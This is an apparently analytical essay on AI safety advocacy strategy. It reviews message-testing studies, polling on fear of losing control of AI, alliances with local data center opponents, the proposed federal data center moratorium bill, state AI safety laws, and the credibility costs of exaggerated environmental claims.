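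### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

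A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. The strongest harm scored exactly 100, so the researchers probably set it at that level and scored the others relative to it. The index would then rank the harms, but it would not measure how many people any of them would bring to a meeting. More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that share includes everyone, whichever harm they read about, and signing takes far less effort than spending an evening at a planning commission meeting.

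Such an index can also make small differences look large. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could make two groups' signing rates differ by almost six percentage points.

Social Change Lab has ties to the climate movement. Its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, and when it proposed the trial, its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. But the researchers assigned participants at random and registered their plans in advance, which left them less room to skew the results toward environmental harm.

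The issues that worry people most may also not be the ones they are most willing to act on. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare but most willing to act on environmental harm, perhaps because they can see something to do about a polluting building and very little to do about autonomous weapons. The news also affects how people feel. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualized images from the chatbot Grok was at its peak.

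Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran a comparable test in the United States. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 people messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each theme had three messages. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 such questions, so each message appeared about

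1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages instead of rating them all highly. But it only compares messages with one another, so some theme had to come last even if all six would have persuaded people to sign a petition. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. A single unpopular message, in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist, pulled down the average for mental health.

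Three of the researchers work for organizations that could benefit if funders followed the paper's recommendation to campaign on everyday harms. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilize the public over AI, and the third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. The fourth author works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Still, extinction also came last in the British trial, which used a different method.

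The two tests agree less about everything else. The message about jobs ranked first in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest that even Americans' concern about jobs may not lead to much action, because participants cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. More importantly for an alliance, the American test included no message about the environment or data centers. The British trial covered environmental harm, but data centers have caused far fewer disputes in Britain. Neither test shows how Americans would choose between a message about their water or power bills and one about extinction.

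People are also poor judges of which messages will move them. In the research behind LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them to act on climate change. But when researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and images of local floods worked better. The success of local images is encouraging for campaigns about a nearby data center. But if urgency also works better than people expect, surveys that ask them to choose among messages could underestimate how well warnings of extinction work.

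### Why warnings of extinction do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, such as a book title saying that everyone will die. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They also remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

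The researchers acknowledge that they took these ideas from other fields and had no experiments showing that they apply to AI. The nuclear freeze movement is an obvious difficulty for these ideas, because it won mass support by warning about the end of civilization. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, and argue that its audience had reference points, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. This is plausible for older viewers, but many supporters of the freeze were born after 1945 and knew the bombing only from pictures and stories, which evidently can help people take a catastrophe seriously.

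Personal experience may also matter less than the paper suggests. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports an October 2025 study of 16 concerns. In that study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. The three greatest concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

Authoritarian control is close to extreme concentration of power, one of the catastrophes that AI safety groups warn about. In the American message test, respondents were likewise more interested in weapons of mass destruction, a form of misuse, than in existential risk. A group can therefore talk to the public about catastrophe without starting with extinction. Concentration of power is probably the best subject to raise at a data center hearing, but it would be a poor way to introduce the risk of losing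 control of AI, because someone who fears what a billionaire might do with AI may assume that the billionaire can control it.

Climate campaigners have had some success linking local harms to a global problem. Transformer observes that they made climate change tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Traffic and coal plants both pollute the air nearby and warm the planet, so removing either source addresses both harms. A data center's local harms are easier to separate from the risks of its AI models, because its operator could reduce the noise without changing the models.

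### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of AI safety groups have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

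Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines with opening sentences about existential risk, one read about immediate harms, one read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

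Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effects were small: 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

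Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not repeat this result, so it was probably due to chance. Participants in every group saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

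This should reassure a residents' group considering an alliance. Hearing an AI safety volunteer talk about extinction at a meeting is unlikely to make neighbors stop caring about their wells. But the experiments do not settle what happens to organizations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts them as evidence against distraction in individuals but points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between grants even if its staff worry about both kinds of harm.

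AI safety groups need evidence about the opposite effect, whether worry about a present harm makes people worry more about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing this. One of their groups read only headlines about immediate harms, and everyone in their third experiment rated existential risks. The article plots each group's average ratings, but its text gives no estimate of how those headlines affected concern about catastrophe. Another researcher could calculate this from the public data.

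Even a clear answer would apply only loosely to data centers, because the immediate harms in the experiments were things AI models do, such as spreading misinformation, showing bias and replacing workers. Someone who learns that a model is biased learns that its makers do not fully control it, which is a step toward worrying about more powerful models. Someone whose electricity bill rises learns nothing about whether developers can control their models. Spending a year fighting a company alongside one's neighbors could also change a person's view of the industry far more than reading five headlines.

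Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that concern will not spread automatically from local harm to catastrophe. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, so people do not seem to have a single level of worry about AI that rises with any bad news. Campaigners would have to make the argument about catastrophe as well as the one about bills.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope present harms can also lead to protection against catastrophe through the law. After a chatbot contributes to a child's suicide, for example, public anger could lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous models, even if the parents who demanded them never thought about extinction.

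British social media law developed in roughly this way. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the posts Instagram had shown her, and attention gradually moved from individual posts to the platform's design. The Online Safety Act then gave a regulator broad powers over platforms, which the government has since extended to chatbots. In that case, however, the harm came from the same product that Parliament chose to regulate. A law addressing complaints about data centers would give regulators experience with water permits and power lines, but very little with testing AI models.

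Trippenbach and colleagues warn that even campaigns about chatbots could end with shallow measures such as age limits. They call the spread of concern to catastrophic risk "contingent" on campaigners deliberately making the connection. Data center campaigns are less directly about AI models, so campaigners would have to work even harder to make that connection.

### Whether fear of losing control has declined

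Some supporters of campaigning on local harms also claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute this to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). If this were true, AI safety groups would have a strong reason to change their message, because concern would have fallen by nearly half while they were warning people.

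Two of the foundation's own staff describe the trend differently. In a paper published four months after the survey, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. Their sources include the foundation's survey and a British government survey from 2023. They also found some mixed evidence, including a Gallup poll suggesting that worry about AI's harms had declined, but they reported no decline close to half.

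Other polls also suggest that a collapse is unlikely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, in which 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a more recent poll, which suggests that this fear had grown by September 2026, although the pollsters may have worded the question differently.

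The level of concern a poll reports depends heavily on which answers are counted. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85% of Americans were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI, including those who were only "somewhat" concerned. The share drops to 58% if only those very or extremely concerned are counted, and to 31% if only the extremely concerned are. Someone who compared the widest count in one survey with a narrower count in another could easily find a fall from 67% to 36% even if nobody had changed their mind. Whatever the cause, campaigners should not use those two figures as evidence of a trend.

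The main obstacle for AI safety groups has been getting people to act on their concern about AI, rather than making them concerned. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, which means many people must expect AI to be dangerous and use it anyway. The Seismic Foundation's survey found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. A safety group at a siting fight will therefore meet plenty of residents who already agree that AI could escape human control, but it would have to persuade them that this danger calls for action.

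### Whether data centers stand in for AI

Residents would be easier to recruit if they were protesting against data centers because they already opposed AI. The Filipino activist Walden Bello (2026), in *Mobilising against two existential threats*, argues that campaigners who target data centers are challenging both climate change and AI. But Bello is recommending a strategy, and activists' neighbors may not share their purpose. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's effects on the environment, thinks the backlash is about data centers themselves.

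Most of the polling supports Masley's view. New Jersey voters objected far more to a data center in their own town than to data centers nationally, and distance would matter little if people opposed data centers mainly as a symbol of AI. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement tended to oppose a nearby data center but wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers grew but dissatisfaction with AI regulation did not, although a growing fear of AI should have raised both.

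Complaints about water and bills may not fully explain the opposition. In early 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs that its data centers caused, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that most of the largest technology companies then signed a similar pledge. Opposition kept rising anyway. People may not have heard of the pledge, or may not have believed it. But if many of them distrust the companies, a better offer on bills will not satisfy them.

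Trippenbach and colleagues suggest an explanation that falls between the two views. They argue that most people see AI as one of several forces, along with money and politics, that make life less secure, rather than as a problem in its own right, and that people who already feel the system works against them are the most suspicious of AI. In the foundation's survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. A focus group participant in Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only dollar signs and wanted to "make everything AI".

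On this account, people see a data center as a symbol of its owners more than of the technology. That would explain why voters who want AI development to continue still oppose data centers, and why so many people in the OpenAI-funded survey said politicians were not listening. AI safety groups share this grievance, but a cut of the profits or a different owner might satisfy residents without making the models safer.

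An experiment could measure how much opposition to data centers depends on their use for AI. Researchers would describe the same building, with the same noise, water use and power demand, to three groups. They would tell one group that it stored bank and hospital records, another that it ran chatbots, and the third that a company would use it to train its most capable model. Any difference in opposition between the groups would come from what they were told the computers do. Ordinary polls cannot separate concern about AI from concern about local harm well, because respondents who see a list of reasons will often tick several. Polls could separate them better by asking people for reasons in their own words before showing any list.

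### Whether recruits would stay

No published study appears to have followed data center activists to see whether they take up AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues called for surveys that track people over time and for data on donations and membership. Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund included interviews with 20 to 30 movement leaders and advocates, but no plan to follow up with the participants in its experiments.

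The closest thing to a test comes from London. PauseAI UK called its February 2026 march a great success of coalition building because its own supporters and those of Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms, attended in equal numbers. That shows both groups could bring people to the same march, but not that anyone adopted the other group's concern. By the end of the year the two groups were marching separately, two weeks apart. Mills reports that speakers and supporters at the December march included the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann of the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, who wanted legal action and state controls on AI. A count of the people who attended both marches would have been better evidence of shared concern than the size of either march.

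In earlier movements, local concern sometimes led to a more general concern and sometimes did not. Edwin Firmage went from opposing the MX missile's basing to opposing the missile itself, but the students who organized in poor neighborhoods in the 1960s could not interest residents in the arms race. These examples don't show how many people move from a local concern to a general one.

A useful study would have to begin before the safety campaigners arrived, or researchers could mistake people who already feared AI for converts. At the first hearings, they would ask residents about their past activism and their views on their bills, local officials, AI companies and AI models. They would record who later met an AI safety group, and survey everyone again when the dispute ended and a year or two after that. Actions would matter more than opinions, so the study should count donations, memberships,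 attendance at events unrelated to the data center, and letters to legislators about AI models.

The study would also need a comparison group. The towns that invite a safety group are probably the ones most interested in AI, so their residents might have joined without a visit. If a group had more invitations than speakers, it could choose towns at random and compare residents of the towns it visited with residents of the towns it did not. The researchers should include both towns that won their fights and towns that lost, because people may stop participating after a win and may be angry or exhausted after a loss. They should also keep surveying people who quit, since a survey of current members would miss them.

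Even a low rate of recruitment could matter to a movement as small as the American one. Suppose that 300 people attend a hearing, 5% of them become seriously concerned about catastrophic risk, and half of those are still active a year later. The group gains

300 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 7.5 people.

At a rate of 5%, four such towns would provide 30 activists, more than attended the Stop the AI Race rally in San Francisco in September. At 0.5%, they would provide three. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the answer largely determines whether recruiting in these towns is worth a small group's time.

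The "World Guardians", one of the groups that the Seismic Foundation identified in its survey, may be more promising recruits than the residents with the strongest local grievance. They are older, fairly affluent and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry more than average about climate change, expect AI to make it worse, and are the most likely of the groups to say that AI has too little regulation. The foundation chose its groups partly for their willingness to act, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. But people like this probably attend data center hearings too, and an AI safety group could reach them through environmental organizations without first winning over a whole town.

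## How an alliance changes what is demanded

Even if fights over data center sites produce recruits who stay, the alliance they join may not demand what AI safety groups want. Allies have to agree on a joint program, and legislators can then choose which parts of it to grant. The result depends on what terms each partner would accept and which partner can get its terms first.

### Which partner can leave first

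An alliance between residents and an AI safety group is open to narrowing, because legislators can offer the residents relief on their power bills and leave out rules for AI models. A little algebra shows how much residents would have to care about AI models to refuse such an offer. Let L be the value they place on local relief and M the value they place on rules for AI models. If they refuse, they have a probability p of winning both and otherwise win nothing. Refusing is worthwhile only if

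p(L + M) > L, or M > L(1 − p)/p.

Residents must value rules for AI models more than relief from their own problems if p is 0.5, and more than four times as much if p is 0.2. Residents who don't care about AI models should take the offer. The formula is too pessimistic if the same offer will still be available next year. People also stay in alliances out of loyalty or because they expect to need their allies again.

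AI safety groups would also be tempted to accept a separate deal if legislators offered strict testing of AI models and nothing on power bills, and the residents would feel abandoned if they did. The partner whose demand is easier for legislators to grant is likely to leave first. In Congress, that is probably the residents. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found congressional Republicans reluctant to restrict data centers, except by making them cover the costs they impose on the power grid.

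### Agreeing on a word

Allies can put off this bargaining by uniting around a word that they each understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for this in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Critch asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness" and remembered 17 different answers, from noticing one's own thoughts to being awake. Most were surprised to learn what the others meant, but nearly all valued consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection. The conversations were informal and Critch reported them from memory, but the point about alliances does not depend on the exact count.

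Such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each additional meaning attracts the people who hold it. Its members also tend to resist clarification, because a precise definition would split them into factions. Habit is enough to cause this, even if nobody is deceiving anyone.

Critch lists "safety" among the confused words in debates about AI. To a parent, a safe chatbot may be one that never encourages a child to commit suicide. An AI safety group wants people to keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Both could sign a petition for safe AI, but a law on children's chatbots might satisfy only the parent. Such confusion is especially risky when the demand is a drastic one, like an international halt to AI training, because governments would have to maintain the halt for years at great sacrifice. Legislators who thought they were voting for child protection would have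 little reason to maintain it.

The ranchers and climate campaigners in the Keystone XL coalition knew that they had different reasons for opposing the pipeline, so theirs was not a conflationary alliance. Groups considering an alliance over data centers could check whether theirs would be conflationary by each writing down the law that would make them stop campaigning.

### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

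The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to write a joint program into law. From the day it took effect, the bill would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centers and upgrading existing ones. It covers any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers facilities with a peak load above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, whatever their computers are used for.

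The ban on upgrades would probably stop companies from putting better chips in their existing buildings. The bill does not define an upgrade, but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks.

The halt would end only after Congress passed one or more laws that met eight conditions and expressly ended it. Different partners care about different conditions.

| What the later laws would have to ensure | Who has most reason to want it |
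|---|---|
| Federal officials approve AI products before release | AI safety groups, parents, civil rights groups |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Unions |
| The public shares the wealth that AI companies generate | Unions, left-wing groups |
| New data centers do not raise power bills | Residents and other ratepayers |
| New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environmental groups |
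| Affected communities can approve or reject a data center | Residents |
| Data centers receive no government subsidy | Taxpayers |
| Data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards | Construction unions |

Only the condition on product approval concerns the safety of AI models. Officials would have to ensure that products are safe and effective and do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity", among other things. The bill's opening findings go further, quoting Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out and a call from Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. But the findings impose no duties, and none of the eight conditions includes that prohibition.

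The bill also regulates the release of AI products but not the training of models. A company could use its existing data centers to train a model that its staff could not control, and then run it internally without releasing it. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on 11 subjects for each data center, including water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not on which models a company trains there. Adding that subject would not require the other partners to give up anything. AI safety groups may have a chance to ask for it, because the bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

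The bill is stricter on exports. The Secretary of Commerce would have to stop sales of chips, computers and networking equipment to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires in the United States. The ban would cover equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale. Probably no country has laws that meet all eight conditions, so the ban would at first apply almost everywhere. It has no end date and would outlast the halt on construction unless Congress repealed it. The ban would make it much harder for companies to respond to the halt by moving training abroad.

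### How the bill holds the partners together

Understanding AI observes that if the bill passed, residents would get a reprieve from construction, and advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights would get leverage. AI companies would be impatient to build again, but they couldn't until Congress regulated them.

Residents, however, would benefit from the halt on its first day. Those who never want a data center nearby would be better off if Congress never passed the later laws, because passing them would let construction resume. The bill tries to solve this by requiring that communities be able to refuse a data center after the halt ends. With that power, residents would have less to fear from the end of the halt, but also less reason to insist on the rules for AI models.

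The bill's list of conditions could not prevent a separate deal, because Congress can override its earlier laws. A later law could protect ratepayers, let towns refuse data centers and end the halt without requiring anyone to review an AI model. AI companies would probably lobby for that version. Part of it is already in the Ratepayer Protection Act, which had recently advanced in the House, according to the Brookings Institution think tank's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The list can therefore keep the alliance together only if residents' groups are willing to oppose a law that gives them what they asked for.

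Construction unions could leave the alliance even sooner, since the promised union jobs would come only from data centers built after the halt. When New York paused large projects, Governor Hochul pointed to wage standards and local hiring, but a plumbers' and pipefitters' union objected that the pause "kills good-paying union jobs", according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

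The sponsors' descriptions of the bill show a small sign of narrowing. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe AI products could threaten, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, her office replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The change may mean little, because the House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), keeps the original phrase, and Ocasio-Cortez still spoke in June of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society.

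AI safety groups would also have to compete over what the general demand should be. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, who has no connection to the bill, agree that opposing data centers should be only a starting point. But they want the movement to go on to push for taxes on AI computation, publicly controlled AI and limits on corporate influence over politics. They regard the AI companies' talk of safety as mostly marketing and want campaigns to stop focusing on superintelligence. A siting fight could grow into a national movement with these demands and still do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

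### Whether moratoria displace rules for AI models

Masley, who is worried about advanced AI but thinks many complaints about data centers are mistaken, fears that a moratorium would let politicians claim they have dealt with AI. Masley suspects that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the companies than one who wants strict rules for AI models. Once a ban passed, voters might think a second AI bill, with rules for models, was unnecessary.

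Masley is unsure about this and makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which is close to what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose. The fear therefore applies mainly to state and local bans, and what state legislatures did in 2026 is a partial test of it.

In late May, Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for developers of the most capable AI models, while a bill on data centers' energy costs and transparency failed in the same session (Eng, *Illinois regulates AI safety but not data centers*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the safety bill on July 6. Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and went further than either by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

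Anger over rising power bills evidently did not crowd out the safety bill. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which is a likely reason. Trade unions helped to block Pritzker's plan to pause tax incentives for data centers, and he had to order the pause without the legislature. In Illinois, rules for AI models were easier to concede than the pause. If the two movements had been allies there, the AI safety groups could have left the alliance early because their demand would have been met first.

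New York also has both kinds of rule, but it adopted its rules for AI models first. Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, in December 2025. In March she signed amendments that narrowed its definition of a large developer to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The legislature passed its own data center moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, and Hochul issued a separate order in July. The moratorium could not have displaced the RAISE Act, which was already law. A better test will be whether New York's legislators go on to strengthen the act.

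The laws in Illinois and New York mostly require companies to disclose and check their own safety practices, and neither would pause training. Masley's fear could still be correct for stronger rules that the companies oppose. His claim is also about voters, so counting laws cannot settle it. Researchers could test it by telling half of a sample that their governor had paused data center construction, then asking everyone how much they wanted a law on AI models.

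There is better evidence that demands narrow. Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, counted about 473 data center bills in the 2026 legislatures, including Congress. About 420 of them were meant to investigate or reduce the problems data centers cause. States had enacted 47 bills or resolutions by the end of July. Bernard notes that dislike of AI itself is a common motive for some local activists but is almost entirely absent from the state bills. Legislators seem to leave out the complaints about AI when they turn local opposition to the buildings into bills.

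### Adding AI models to local bans

Some people worried about AI catastrophe have proposed putting AI risk back into the demands made of local and state governments. A county that banned data centers could add a clause forbidding companies to offer untested AI models there, and a statewide ballot measure could do the same. A court might well strike down the county's clause on the grounds that AI models are outside a county's authority. Supporters would accept a legal fight because it would make people ask what an untested model is.

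Residents would bear much of the risk. A developer could use the clause to challenge the whole ban in court, and a small township may not be able to afford the case. A county would also struggle to enforce the clause, even if courts upheld it, because companies supply AI models over the internet. Illinois courts probably would not uphold it, because the state's new safety law reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's constitution limits a ballot initiative to one subject, and opponents could argue that data centers and AI models are separate subjects.

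The proposal also assumes that many voters would not notice the clause, which seems to conflict with the aim of making them think about AI models. If the measure passed, nobody could tell how many people had voted for the clause. A separate advisory question on the same ballot would avoid this problem without putting the ban at risk. The nuclear freeze campaign showed that people will vote on a general danger without a local grievance, and a respectable result would give AI safety groups a number to show legislators.

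### A broad program without a siting demand

AI safety groups can also build a broad coalition without taking a position on data centers. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that union representatives sat beside conservative academics, and progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president met supporters of Trump. The organizers left out the AI industry because they had seen companies dominate similar meetings.

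The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles. Signatories include former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. One principle would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Others concern children, jobs, monopolies and legal liability. None of the 33 mentions data centers, water or electricity.

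A company therefore cannot satisfy this coalition by moving a building or recycling its cooling water. Partners can still use local grievances to attract people without changing the coalition's demands. The campaign group Ekō mentions rising energy bills when it asks for signatures in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), although the declaration itself does not mention them.

At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each position. In a poll that the institute commissioned with Tavern Research, every principle had at least 69% support, with those on monopolies and concentrated control the lowest. But respondents did not have to give anything up for these principles, and signatories agree only with their "spirit". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website now lists Mustafa Suleyman as a signatory. He runs AI at Microsoft, one of the largest builders of data centers, and could hardly have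 signed a call for a moratorium.

The declaration may be partly a conflationary alliance, since people can agree that humanity must stay in control while disagreeing about what control requires. The prohibition on superintelligence is more precise, but it could lose support, because a strong law on children's chatbots would satisfy many of the parents and teachers long before any government banned superintelligence. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, told Nguyen that a wider coalition could put more pressure on legislators than teachers could alone. That is a good reason for teachers to join, but it does not commit them to staying once they have won on child safety.

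Without a siting demand, the coalition also lacks the hearings and votes that make data center opposition effective. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. As a charity, it cannot campaign for candidates. It can show that people from hostile political camps agree, but it still needs a bill for them to support.

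### California's carbon market

California legislators put local and general demands in separate laws and passed them together. Under its 2006 climate law, the state planned a cap-and-trade market in which a refinery could buy permits instead of cutting its own carbon emissions. That makes sense for the climate, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But the refinery's neighbors breathe the soot and other pollutants from its chimneys, and their air gets no cleaner when a factory elsewhere makes the cuts.

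In 2009 environmental justice groups sued the state's Air Resources Board. A judge ruled in 2011 that the board had not properly examined alternatives to the market. The board redid its analysis and went ahead, holding its first permit auction in November 2012. The lawsuit slowed a climate policy that many environmental organizations supported, but it did not give the refinery's neighbors cleaner air.

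When the legislature extended the market in July 2017, it also passed Assembly Bill 617, which required the state to monitor the air in heavily polluted communities and draw up plans to clean it, and required older industrial plants to install better pollution controls. Many environmental justice groups still opposed the extension, partly because it stopped local air districts from limiting carbon dioxide at plants in the market. The Illinois safety law similarly took power over AI away from local governments. In both states, a general state policy reduced the influence of people who relied on local rules.

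The California laws suggest how an AI alliance could bargain. The partners could support two separate laws, one on AI models and one on electricity bills, and each could refuse to endorse its own law unless the other came to a vote in the same week. Both would then get something at the same time, and neither would have to vouch for the other's claims. Illinois legislators had separate bills on AI safety and data centers before them in spring 2026, but passing one did not depend on passing the other.

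## What an alliance does to credibility

Allies who share a platform at a zoning hearing often vouch for each other's claims, which they wouldn't need to do if they were passing two laws side by side. This is riskier for an AI safety group than for the residents. A town can measure the noise from a data center or read the company's water permit, so it doesn't have to trust the person complaining. But most people judge a warning that a future AI model might escape human control partly by who gives it, because nobody can measure the chance of that happening.

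Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

A listener might think that the danger has a 5% chance of being real, and that campaigners are ten times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. Their warning would then raise the listener's estimate to about 34%. If the listener had caught the campaigners repeating a convenient falsehood, and decided that they were only twice as likely rather than ten times, the same warning would raise the estimate to only about 10%.

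### Masley's case for honesty

Masley argues that AI safety groups should never use local complaints they know to be false to recruit people. Talk of extinction already sounds strange, and people suspect that anyone with extreme beliefs will use them to excuse breaking ordinary rules. A group that misleads a town about water because it thinks humanity is at stake confirms that suspicion. Its listeners may then dismiss the risk of losing control of AI as another rumor.

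False claims also affect who joins. Masley expects bad statistics to attract careless thinkers, but AI safety depends on careful judgment about very uncertain questions. He wants campaigners to stop using these statistics to attract people, but he doesn't want to shun anyone who has believed them.

Masley also worries that exaggerated environmental claims strengthen the belief that AI is useless. Many people told him they had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was so bad for the environment, so they had not seen how quickly the models were improving. Someone who sees each chatbot question as a shameful waste may also find it hard to see the technology as powerful, and if AI seems useless, it gives them no reason to fear superintelligence.

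The argument about trust is the strongest of these. The argument about uselessness comes from Masley's own conversations, and cause and effect could be reversed, since people who already despise AI may be more willing to believe the worst about its water use. Honesty also doesn't guarantee trust. One of Masley's readers pointed out that people still invent stories about members of effective altruism, Masley's movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false claims, but he is concerned that a group in an alliance might be tempted to.

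### A figure a thousand times too high

In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a Google data center proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Google's filing gave a rate of 169 liters a second, which over a year comes to

169 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 5,329,584,000 liters.

A government document put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 liters, and dividing one number by the other gives 1,045. In Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, the giveaway was the second number. It implied that each resident used less than 0.2 liters a day, about a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. The document had labeled cubic meters as liters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters. The correct ratio is

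5,329,584,000 / 5,097,946,720 ≈ 1.05.

WIRED (2025) reported that Hao publicly acknowledged the error and thanked Masley. In the corrected text, published that December, Hao (2025) wrote that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

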